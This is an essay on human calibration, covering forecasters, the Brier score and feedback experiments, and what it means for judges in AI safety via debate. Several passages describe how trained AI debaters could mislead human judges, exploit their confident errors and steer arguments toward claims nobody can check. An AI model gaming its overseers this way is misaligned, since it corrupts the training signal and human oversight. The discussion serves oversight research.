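# Domain expertise and outcome feedback as predictors of human calibration

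## Calibration, and why it matters who judges an AI debate

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the claims prove true. A well-calibrated person who says "80%" many times is right about 80% of the time. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied this for decades, because anyone who acts on expert advice has to decide how far to trust an expert's confidence. Calibration has also become a concern in AI safety research, where some proposals for supervising very capable systems rely on people to judge arguments they could not have produced themselves.

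A stated probability is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) treat it as a degree of belief in a proposition whose truth the person does not yet know. On this view, there is no objectively correct number to compare it with. The psychologists Stone and Opel note that most studies, mainly for simplicity, use questions with two possible answers, such as whether an event will occur, and ask how likely it is.

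A single outcome tells us almost nothing about whether a probability was well judged, unless the probability was 0% or 100%, which one case can refute. Someone who puts 70% on a claim that turns out false may have judged well, since claims at 70% should be false three times in ten. But if someone puts 70% on 10,000 independent claims and only 25 of them are true, to take an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, the judgements are poorly calibrated.

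### Measuring calibration

A person's calibration is usually shown as a calibration curve. To draw one, an examiner collects the probabilities the person gave for many claims whose truth the examiner knows or will soon learn, and groups them into ranges, such as 60% to 69%. For each range, the examiner plots the share of claims that were true against the average stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line.

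Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 90% to 100 claims, and 75 of them are true. On a calibration plot, this point lies 15 percentage points below the diagonal. The judge is overconfident, which means that the stated probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the results justify. If 97 of the claims had been true, the judge would have been underconfident, because the stated probabilities would have been too close to one half. For probabilities below one half, overconfidence puts the point above the diagonal, as when a judge assigns 10% to claims that prove true 25% of the time.

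Calibration is hard to judge from a few claims. If a perfectly calibrated judge marks 100 claims at 90%, about 90 of them will be true, give or take three or so, and the number will almost never be as low as 75. With only ten claims, seven or fewer will be true about 7% of the time. Testing many judges on ten claims each will therefore make some well-calibrated judges look badly overconfident.

Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, so the base rate (the share of claims that are true) is 60%. A judge who says 60% for every claim is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which claims to believe. This judge lacks discrimination, also called resolution, which is how well a person's probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

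The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. The judge who said 90% about 100 claims, 75 of them true, scores 0.21. Saying 75% every time would have scored 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between 90% and 75%.

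That is no accident. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out for the case of a single probability per claim:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + (1/N) Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² − (1/N) Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)²

Here N is the number of claims and c is the base rate. The sums run over the different probabilities the judge used, where rₜ is one such probability, nₜ is the number of claims that received it, and cₜ is the share of those claims that proved true. The first term depends only on the set of claims and measures how uncertain their outcomes are. The second term is the penalty for poor calibration. The third is the credit for discrimination, which grows as the judge sorts the claims into groups whose results differ more from the base rate.

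An example with three imaginary judges shows how the parts combine. All three assess the same 100 claims, 60 of which are true. Judges B and C sort the claims into the same two piles of 50, one with 45 true claims and the other with 15, and differ only in the probabilities they assign to each pile.

| Judge | Stated probabilities | Base-rate uncertainty | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
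|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every claim | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% for one pile, 30% for the other | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| C | 100% for one pile, 20% for the other | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Judge C does almost as well as judge B and much better than judge A, but is completely certain of five false claims. These errors worsen its score by one hundredth of a point on an ordinary examination, but they can worsen it much more when an opponent chooses which claims the judge will rule on.

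### How a debate comes to rest on one claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, the best strategy for both systems is to be honest. The judge is like a spectator at a game of Go who could never find the best opening move but can still count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and so learn something about which player chose better.

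The full case for an answer may be a tree of arguments and counterarguments too large for anyone to read, so the debaters follow a single branch. One debater breaks its argument into subclaims, the smaller claims it depends on. The dispute moves to one of them, which the debater may break up again. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with software. One system writes a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it and claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls an outside library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version of the library in use differs from the documentation. The human judge now has a small question, which they can answer without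 understanding the rest of the code.

The judge has to rule on only one fact about a library, which saves work but is also a weakness, because that ruling decides whether the whole change passes. If the judge puts 90% on the author's account and the account is false, the author wins and its training rewards it for broken code. No other part of the argument can offset the error, because the debaters did not pursue the other branches. Where the size of the reward depends on the judge's probability, a judge who said 55% would have sent a much weaker false signal. In the prover-estimator version of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the largest rewards come in the final round, when human judgement enters.

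Not every error does this damage. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training. They worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that makes judges repeatedly accept the same kind of false claim. They list good human input among the assumptions the scheme's safety depends on, and expect it to be one of the hardest to secure. Training may also amplify a systematic error. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the judges' decisions could settle most debates. Such a model would learn the judges' misplaced confidence along with their good judgment.

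Trained debaters also change which questions a judge faces. A judge may be wrong about one ordinary question in a hundred, but the questions that reach judges at the end of a debate may not be ordinary. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, warns that these questions may look nothing like the ones people normally meet, and that most of them could fall inside the small fraction that people get wrong. Judge C is therefore a worse prospect than the Brier score suggests, because a debater that has learned where judge C's five confident errors in a hundred are can exploit them.

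An unsure judge does far less harm than a confidently wrong one. Irving and colleagues make a similar distinction between debaters. On questions that people cannot judge well, a debater that admits ignorance does no harm, while one that misleads the judge could be disastrous. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges gave probabilities, so a judge who had learned nothing from a debate could report low confidence. If judges are well calibrated, or at least avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater can exploit, debate should remain useful even when it cannot settle every question. Judges will still be wrong fairly often. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which left more than four answers in ten wrong. So it matters a good deal how sure judges are when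 they are wrong, and whether anyone can find out in advance which judges to trust. UK AISI asks in its research agenda on human supervision, *Cognitive Science*, whether training should give less weight to less calibrated raters.

### Forecasters and bridge players, doctors and analysts

Experts are the obvious candidates for trustworthy judges. The standard account in the literature on expert confidence is that weather forecasters and expert bridge players state probabilities that match results because they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. On this account, clinicians and intelligence analysts state probabilities that don't match results because they find out late, vaguely, or never.

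The idea that good calibration comes from feedback has been around for a long time. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence, and all of them receive regular feedback on their judgements. A 2025 report on calibration by the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, compares doctors diagnosing pneumonia with forecasters predicting rain and attributes the difference in their calibration to feedback rather than talent. The comparison comes from Morgan (2014), *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a paper on when and how to ask experts for probabilities in public policy.

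*Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in the policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that Sherman Kent, an early head of estimates at the CIA, lamented his analysts' reluctance to state their confidence explicitly, and that this reluctance largely persists. When an analyst writes that an attack "may" happen, there is no number to compare with events. This is a different failing from a doctor's overconfident 80%, and it is not obvious that the two should be grouped together.

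Researchers were at first more tentative about attributing good calibration to feedback than they later became. In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and that people in most other studies were not. They said one might assume that the forecasters' years of daily practice with probabilities explained this. For forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's high temperature, they said it was unclear whether good calibration came from training, experience, special instructions or the particular quantities that forecasters deal with.

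### The argument in four premises

Applied to debate, the standard story becomes an argument about who can be a judge. In this argument, a novel subclaim is one whose truth nobody has established and which resembles few settled cases.

1. Some groups of experts state calibrated probabilities within their field, and others do not.
2. Rapid, unambiguous feedback is what separates them.
3. Calibration that people learn from such feedback does not carry over to questions on which they get no feedback.
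4. Novel subclaims are questions of that kind.

The conclusion is that knowledge of a field does not by itself make a judge's probabilities trustworthy.

The conclusion needs only the premise that expert groups differ. If physicians know a great deal of medicine and still state poor probabilities, then knowledge is not enough, whatever the cause. The remaining premises extend the doubt to experts with good records. If they are all true, a forecaster with twenty years of nearly perfect calibration curves is no safer a judge of a novel subclaim than a physician with very poor ones. Anyone choosing judges would then be unable to solve the problem by hiring people with good records.

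The premise that expert groups differ looks like the safest of the four, but calibration is a property of individuals, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that pooling many people's answers can hide large differences between them. A profession with poor average calibration may therefore still include some excellent judges. Pooling can also mislead when a study asks many people only a few questions, because a handful of deceptive ones (such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia) will make almost anyone look overconfident.

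The contrast between forecasters and physicians cannot by itself establish the feedback premise, which is a causal claim. The two groups differ in how fast they learn the result, but also in how predictable their subject is, how common the events are, and whether anybody asks them for a number. Any of these differences might produce the same pattern. If predictability explains it, giving debate judges quick results on practice questions might do little for them, and the premise about carrying over would not apply, since there would be no calibration learned from feedback to carry over. The doubt about novel subclaims could still hold, because such claims may simply be hard to predict.

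Whether calibration carries over to a new domain depends on what feedback teaches. It might teach people how to use the probability scale. They would learn how often they are right when they feel fairly sure, and stop saying 95% when 70% would be accurate. That skill should carry over. Or feedback might teach them how often particular outcomes occur in familiar kinds of cases, which doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. The Behavioural Insights Team leans toward the general skill, comparing calibration to good weightlifting form, which anyone can learn and apply to any weight. The same report attributes the forecasters' calibration to feedback in their own line of work. Both can be true, but the more a forecaster's calibration depends on knowing the local weather, the less it would help someone judging a debate.

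The premise about novel subclaims has good support for at least some of what debate is meant to handle. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that research on making AI systems safe includes many tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One way to test judges is to run trial debates in mathematics, where an examiner can compare their judgements with the right answers, but Buhl and colleagues concede that the results may not hold in fields without such answers. A reader of the post on dodging systematic errors asked how anyone could measure a judge's error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers.

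Some claims that the judge has not yet checked can be checked, however. In the software example, the judge can look up which version of the library is in use and does not need calibration. The premise fits other claims much better, such as the claim that a safety test on a small AI model will still work on one a hundred times larger. The debaters choose where the argument goes, so they influence how many subclaims of each kind the judge meets, and training will reward a debater with a weak case for steering toward claims that nobody can look up.

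## Quick and clear results: weather forecasters

The best support for the feedback premise comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster at the US National Weather Service gives a probability of rain for a particular place over a 12-hour period, in steps of ten percentage points. Rain means at least one hundredth of an inch in the official gauge, so the forecaster can find out within a day or so whether it rained. Someone who covers three periods on each of 200 shifts a year makes 600 of these forecasts.

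The service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to Murphy and Winkler's *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). It also prepares "objective forecasts", probabilities that a statistical procedure calculates without human judgement. Forecasters see these before deciding on their own probabilities.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, think that these circumstances may well be ideal for human forecasting. The difficulty for anyone trying to explain the forecasters' calibration is that there are so many favourable circumstances, and they nearly always come together:

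- The event has a fixed definition, place and time.
- The result comes quickly and nobody disputes it.
- Rain is common. It falls in roughly a fifth of daytime periods across the United States.
- Forecasters put a number on their uncertainty every working day.
- The same question comes up thousands of times, in many kinds of weather.
- Computer forecasts and local climate records supply a starting figure.
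- Somebody scores the forecasts.
- People rely on the forecasts, and some of them complain or suggest improvements.
- The forecast cannot change the weather.

A judge in an AI debate may also state a probability, but would have few of weather forecasters' other advantages. It therefore matters which advantages explain the forecasters' good calibration.

### The early record

Forecasters were not always well calibrated. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every prediction carry a weight showing how sure the forecaster was. Of his 1,951 predictions, those he called "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time and those he called "doubtful" 78.7%. He could clearly tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones, but his calibration could not be checked because he had not said what percentage "doubtful" stood for.

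Later forecasters did state percentages. Lichtenstein and colleagues brought the results together:

| Published | Forecasts | How the probabilities compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| 1951, Salt Lake City | 1,095 of rain | Too high over most of the scale |
| 1958 | 12,635 of wind, cloud, rain and other events | Better than in 1951 |
| 1962 | 4,138 of rain | Overconfident at both ends of the scale |
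| 1968, Hartford | 6,110 of rain | Anything from too low to too high, depending on the definition of rain |
| 1969, whole United States | Over 16,800 for each of three lead times | Off by 3 to 5 percentage points on average |
| 1974, Great Falls and Seattle | 7,188 of rain | Too high |

Weather forecasters got their reputation from national figures published in 1969, which cover April 1967 to March 1968. The average gap between the stated probability and the share of rainy periods was only 3 percentage points for the period immediately after the forecast, and 5 points two periods later.

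The nationwide programme was then about two years old, but the table does not clearly show that forecasters learned from results, because the studies differ in place, forecasters and type of event, and the 1974 forecasts were worse than those of 1967–68. Murphy, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues consulted, gave two reasons for the good national figures. Forecasters had by then gained years of experience with probabilities, and the national data came from their ordinary work, while some of the other data came from experiments or concerned events that forecasters did not usually put probabilities on. Only the first reason is about learning. The forecasters in the 1974 experiment could see whether it rained just as quickly as their colleagues on duty.

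Clear feedback requires a precise definition of the event being forecast. In the Hartford study, the statisticians could not tell whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of rain, meaning less than a hundredth of an inch, so they scored the same forecasts both ways. With traces counted, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated but the 12-hour forecasts were too low. Without them, the 12-hour forecasts were very well calibrated but the six-hour forecasts were too high. A forecaster who received the wrong score would have learned to correct an error that did not exist.

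Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine and experimental forecasts in the United States that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They also found an average skill score of about 31% for a sample of National Weather Service forecasts. The skill score is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the score from always forecasting the base rate. Judge B from the previous section, whose Brier score was 0.15 against 0.24 for the base rate, has a skill score of 37.5%.

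### The Zierikzee experiment

The nearest thing meteorology has to a direct test of feedback took place at Zierikzee, a town in the south-west of the Netherlands. Forecasters there gave probabilities for wind speed, visibility and precipitation over six-hour periods. In 1982, Murphy and the Dutch meteorologist Harald Daan reported that the forecasters had overforecast in the first year, meaning that events happened less often than their probabilities implied.

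At the start of the second year, the forecasters received a report on how their probabilities had compared with the weather, and their forecasts that year were better than in the first. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) summarises the comparison of the two years that Murphy and Daan published in 1984.

The title names two causes, feedback and experience, but the experiment cannot separate them because every forecaster who got the report had also just spent a year practising. Some might have improved without the report, by becoming used to the probability scale.

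The weather may also have differed between the two years. If the forecasters gave strong winds an average probability of 30% in both years, but strong winds occurred 20% of the time in the first year and 28% in the second, most of the overforecasting would disappear without any change in how they forecast. A control group would have dealt with both problems. If half the forecasters had started the second year without the report, both halves would have had the same weather and the same extra practice, and any difference between them could reasonably be attributed to the report.

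The experiment had no control group, but it suggests which kind of feedback might matter. Outcome feedback is learning what happened in each case, while calibration feedback is a summary of how one's stated probabilities compared with results. The Zierikzee forecasters had outcome feedback from the first day, since they could observe the wind and rain, but they still overforecast over the first year as a whole. They may have been improving during that year, which an annual figure would hide. Still, a year of quick, unambiguous results did not remove the bias, and the improvement came after someone showed the forecasters a summary of their results. Laboratory experiments can separate the two kinds of feedback more cleanly.

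There is also evidence that forecasters can do well without long experience. When instructors and students in a weather laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made short-range probability forecasts, even the inexperienced forecasters did well, except on events that happened very rarely or almost always. Much of forecasters' apparent skill may therefore come from the task.

### Rare events and unfamiliar questions

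Tornadoes are a useful test because the forecasters have the same training and the same habit of stating probabilities, and they still learn within hours whether a tornado has been reported. But a tornado in any one district on any one day is very unlikely. In the 1970s, Murphy and Winkler had forecasters put probabilities on tornadoes, which even a busy forecaster would seldom see.

Forecasters learn much less from results when an event is rare. A forecaster whose probabilities are always twice as high as they should be might give a 40% chance of rain on 100 days and see rain on about 20 of them. A calibrated forecaster would almost never see so few, so the error is obvious. If the same forecaster gives a 2% chance of a tornado on 100 days when the right figure is 1%, the most likely results are no tornado or one. But a calibrated forecaster who said 2% would also see no more than one tornado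 about 40% of the time, so the forecaster learns almost nothing about the tornado forecasts from 100 quick, clear results. Reports may also miss tornadoes that touch down in empty country, which makes the results less clear.

The number of informative results matters as well as how quickly they arrive. A forecaster can collect enough of them on rain in a season, but doing so for a rare event could take a whole career.

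Familiarity with the type of question may also matter, but the evidence is thin. In one experiment, Murphy and Winkler asked two forecasters for a temperature that the next day's high was equally likely to be above or below. The forecasters then gave the probability that the high would fall within a band of 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit centred on that temperature. In 241 of these judgements, their probabilities were too high across the whole range they used. Forecasters routinely predict temperature and learn the result the next day, but this way of asking about it was unusual. With only two people, the result could easily reflect their personal habits, and Murphy and Winkler's 1977 conclusion about temperature was favourable. The experiment also did not test questions outside meteorology. It still gives some reason to doubt that forecasters who are well calibrated on one question will be well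 calibrated on a different question about the same weather.

### The Weather Channel

The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, also publishes rain probabilities on its website. Its audience and incentives differ from those of the National Weather Service, but its forecasters predict the same weather and can find out what happened just as quickly.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded the forecasts on The Weather Channel's website every day from November 2004 to January 2006. They began with one city in each US state and dropped eight whose weather station was too far away or at too different an altitude. That left 169,163 forecasts for 42 cities, made zero to nine days ahead.

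The Weather Channel's same-day rain forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not at low probabilities. It rained after 5.5% of the 4,930 same-day forecasts that gave a 20% chance of rain. The bias was worse in the warm half of the year, when the average same-day forecast was 26.2% and rain fell in 17.6% of the forecast periods.

Forecasters may overstate the chance of rain to avoid blame. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested this explanation for the 1951 Salt Lake City forecasts, since people are quicker to complain when they get wet without an umbrella than when they carry one unnecessarily. Commercial broadcasters seem to have even more reason to exaggerate, but the bias isn't limited to television, since the 1951 forecasters worked for the government. Those forecasters also overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability scale, whereas The Weather Channel's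 same-day forecasts were well calibrated in the middle of the scale.

Bickel and Kim found a more mundane cause in the software. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited the verbal forecast, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the rain probability itself. An algorithm then adjusted the underlying figures as little as possible to fit the new words. It counted any probability up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly the same. This would explain the bias at the low end better than fear of complaints does. It may also help explain the summer bias, because forecasters probably add isolated thunderstorms more often in summer. Bickel and Kim did not have the chance to change the software and see whether the bias went away, so hedging may still have played some part.

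If the software was the main cause, the case does not count against feedback, because feedback can only correct a number that somebody chose. A forecaster who picked "isolated thunder" and saw a dry afternoon had not chosen the 20%, and so had no estimate of their own to reconsider. The website covered 98,000 places worldwide, far more than any forecaster could follow, and it did not archive past forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to collect them day by day. The results were public and quick, but nobody could compare them with past forecasts, at least on the website.

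The company's forecasts were not poor overall. Bickel and Kim compared their skill scores with those that Murphy and Winkler had published in 1992:

| Months and forecasts | Same day | One day ahead | Two days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, Murphy and Winkler's figures | 57% | 38% | 30% |
| October–March, The Weather Channel | 44% | 39% | 29% |
| April–September, Murphy and Winkler's figures | 37% | 24% | 21% |
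| April–September, The Weather Channel | 23% | 19% | 15% |

In winter the two sets are close except for same-day forecasts. In summer The Weather Channel does worse throughout. The forecasts come from different decades and places, so small differences mean little.

A much larger comparison followed. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. They found that in most cases The Weather Channel's forecasts added no skill to those of the National Weather Service. But the government forecasts had a bias of their own, in the opposite direction:

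| Average forecast minus how often it rained | One day ahead, cool months | One day ahead, warm months |
|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | 1.7 points too low | 3.0 points too low |
| The Weather Channel | 3.2 points too high | 0.6 points too high |

Part of the government's shortfall comes from how its website displayed forecasts. The site did not show probabilities of 0% and generally did not show 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, as most readers would, so a forecaster's 10% was usually recorded as 0%. These errors are also averages over all forecasts, so a provider could have an average error of zero and still be badly calibrated if its high probabilities were too high and its low ones too low.

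In the earlier study, The Weather Channel's one-day-ahead forecasts had a summer bias of 6.4 points. That bias nearly disappeared in the later study, possibly because the company had changed its methods, but that study also used many more stations and collected its forecasts at a different time of day.

### The computer's share

Weather forecasters' calibration is partly due to computer guidance. If a forecaster starts from a well-calibrated computer probability and moves it only a little, the result will be well calibrated even if the forecaster has learned nothing from feedback. Murphy and Winkler recognised this problem early. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) described three of their experiments with working forecasters, one of which tested how computer guidance affected rain probabilities. The Great Falls and Seattle forecasts in the first table came from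 an experiment of this kind, in which forecasters gave one probability before they saw the computer's output and another afterwards. Lichtenstein and colleagues combined both sets in one curve, which shows that the pooled forecasts were too high but not whether the guidance helped.

The Weather Channel's forecasters rarely changed the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead, so those forecasts show how the computer did largely on its own. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, although it rained in about a fifth of all periods. Its skill score was minus 12%, worse than always quoting the base rate. Bickel and Kim credited the human forecasters with adding considerable skill up to six days ahead. They may be right, but nearer forecasts are also easier, and the data do not include the computer's unedited forecasts for those days.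 The difficulty of forecasting further ahead does not by itself excuse the computer's poor calibration, because its probabilities could have stayed close to the base rate.

For many years, human forecasters improved on raw computer output. Wright and colleagues cite work from 1985 in which human forecasts beat the available statistical techniques for certain kinds of weather. In a 2013 study, *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues reported that forecasters at the US centre had improved on computer models by 20% to 40% in some precipitation forecasts over two decades. They measured accuracy rather than calibration. Stern had already noted in the 2000s, in *Combining Human and Computer Generated Forecasts*, that better computer guidance made it harder for people to add anything. These studies predate the use of machine-learning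 models in daily forecasting, so they are a poor guide to how much a human forecaster adds today. Because computer guidance has improved, a good calibration record from a modern forecasting office is weaker evidence of human skill than the record of 1967–68.

### Features that weather forecasting cannot separate

Some of the conditions that favour good calibration are the same for all weather forecasters. For example, their forecasts don't affect the weather, so the outcome is always a fair test of the forecast. A doctor who predicts that a patient will get worse, by contrast, may prevent it by treating the patient. Because this condition never varies in meteorology, comparing weather forecasters can't show how much worse calibration would be if forecasts did affect outcomes.

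Rain is fairly predictable a day ahead, and forecasters soon see whether they were right. Rain a week ahead is much less predictable, and they wait a week for the result. If they do better on tomorrow's rain, it would be hard to tell from a study of forecasters alone whether they learn more from the quick feedback or tomorrow's rain is easier to predict.

Blackjack dealers, like weather forecasters, get quick feedback. They see thousands of hands every week and learn the result of each within minutes. Yet Wright and colleagues report that when Wagenaar and Keren tested dealers in 1986 on how often certain hands come up, the dealers were no better calibrated than lay people. Wagenaar and Keren thought this was because dealers had no reason to pay attention to the results. Dealers follow fixed rules and don't have to predict anything, whereas a forecaster has to commit to a number before the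 weather arrives, and other people will see how good it was.

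## Which kinds of feedback correct confidence

The blackjack dealers were not well calibrated despite getting quick results, but the Zierikzee forecasters improved after seeing a summary of their record. The kind of feedback seems to matter, and psychologists have tested several kinds separately, mostly in short laboratory sessions.

### What each kind can teach

With outcome feedback, a doctor who gave a patient an 80% chance of pneumonia learns from the X-ray that the patient does not have it. With calibration feedback, she learns that only 20 of the 50 patients she put at 80% had pneumonia. Environmental feedback is information about how the task works, such as the fact that a high fever is associated with pneumonia. Although it is called feedback, the doctor could get this information from a textbook before judging any patients.

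These distinctions go back to the forecasting researchers Benson and Önkal. Stone and Opel (2000) adopted them in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* and used the broader term "performance feedback" for summaries of a person's calibration or discrimination.

The parts of the Brier score suggest that calibration feedback should improve calibration and environmental feedback should improve discrimination. Judge C from the first section put 100% on a pile of claims of which 90% were true, and 20% on a pile of which 30% were true. Calibration feedback would give judge C those two results. By saying 90% and 30% from then on, judge C would remove the calibration penalty and do exactly as well as judge B, without learning anything about the claims. The credit for discrimination would not change, because the piles would be the same. To earn more of it, judge C would have to sort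 the claims better, which takes knowledge of the subject that environmental feedback can supply.

Outcome feedback contains the information needed for both improvements. A person who recorded every forecast and result could draw their own calibration curve and notice which signs tend to go with which results. But people who receive only outcomes have to do this work themselves, usually from memory.

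### Why one result says little about a 70%

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that her 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time or only 55% of the time. If she says 70% and the event happens, the chance that she is calibrated rises from 50% to only 56%, which is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.55). If the event does not happen, the chance falls to 40%, which is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45).

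Ten results would also be too few to tell a calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one, for the same reason that ten claims are too few to test a judge. About 100 would make the difference fairly clear, since the calibrated forecaster would have about 70 successes and the overconfident one about 55. But the forecaster would then have to remember 100 forecasts and the probability she gave each.

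A forecaster can also easily learn the wrong thing from a single result. When a team she gave a 70% chance of winning loses, there is usually a particular reason, such as an injury or a late goal, and she may change her mind about the team even though she had allowed for a loss three times in ten. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, cite earlier reviewers who explained the weakness of outcome feedback in much the same way. The latest result contains noise, so the forecaster can't easily tell an error in her judgement from bad luck.

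### Showing people their own record

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the most intensive test of calibration feedback. Volunteers completed 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions, stating a probability for each answer. After each session, the experimenters gave every person a calibration curve and several scores, and discussed them for five to ten minutes. Calibration clearly improved, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, and about 2,000 further judgements added very little. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

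The gains from training carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others. If the training had taught people how sure to be when they feel sure, it should have helped on all of them.

Benson and Önkal (1992) compared several kinds of feedback on forecasts of American college football games. According to Stone and Opel, calibration feedback improved participants' calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but did not change their discrimination. A group that received feedback on its discrimination did not improve on any measure. That is not very surprising, because knowing that your probabilities fail to separate winners from losers does not help you pick winners.

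Another group received only outcomes. Each week these participants forecast 55 games, and at the start of the next session they saw their earlier predictions beside the actual scores. Niu and Harvey report that the group's overconfidence fell over four weeks, while its Brier scores and calibration got worse. Both can happen because overconfidence here is an average, so probabilities that are too high can cancel others that are too low. No group went without feedback, so practice alone might explain either change.

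Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 84 psychology students who knew little about art history 100 slides of artworks, five a minute. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half of the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how well an earlier group of students had done.

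The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups. In one, 29 students each received their own calibration curve and two to five minutes of advice, mostly about avoiding extreme probabilities. In another, 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on the typical features of each period and took a short quiz. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

| Measure, before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | Neither |
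|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence on easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination on hard slides (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score on hard slides (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but had no effect on discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination and raised the share of hard slides that students judged correctly from 57% to 71%. But it did not reduce their overconfidence, and nearly tripled it on the easy slides. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the features of each period too much like firm rules, so the students thought they had learned more than they had.

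Most professional education resembles the lecture in Stone and Opel's study. They note that medical and clinical psychology programmes mostly teach the signs of illness and give little guidance on turning that knowledge into probabilities. Their results suggest that such teaching can make people more accurate and more overconfident at the same time, so domain expertise gained this way may not produce good calibration.

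The benefit of calibration feedback was less impressive than it looks in the table. Students who received it improved more than the control group on the hard slides, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and on the easy slides it could well be chance. They improved mostly by no longer answering 0% or 100%, the most common answers in the other two groups. They kept most of their answers between 30% and 70%, which made them slightly underconfident on the easy slides. Their Brier score on the hard slides was 0.259, still slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

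The lecture improved the Brier score more than calibration feedback did, but calibration feedback did more to eliminate confident errors, which a debater could exploit.

### Results without a summary

Quick, clear outcome feedback has had mixed results on its own. Keren (1988) gave people outcome feedback on unrelated general-knowledge questions and on a visual task in which they judged whether a gap was on the left or the right. The feedback did not improve their confidence judgements on either task. Subbotin (1996) asked people which of two European capitals or countries was larger. Outcome feedback reduced underconfidence on the easy pairs but did not affect overconfidence on the hard ones. It had no effect when the questions were a mixture of unrelated ones.

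Winman and Juslin (1993) asked participants which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes and told them after each answer whether they were right. The participants were overconfident at first, but their overconfidence disappeared during the experiment. A group without feedback stayed overconfident throughout.

Niu and Harvey conclude from studies like these that outcome feedback corrects confidence when the questions are related, meaning similar enough that people can learn something about one from the result of another. This is plausible, but the earlier evidence for it is limited. Subbotin found that feedback on related questions helped only where people were underconfident, and Benson and Önkal had no control group.

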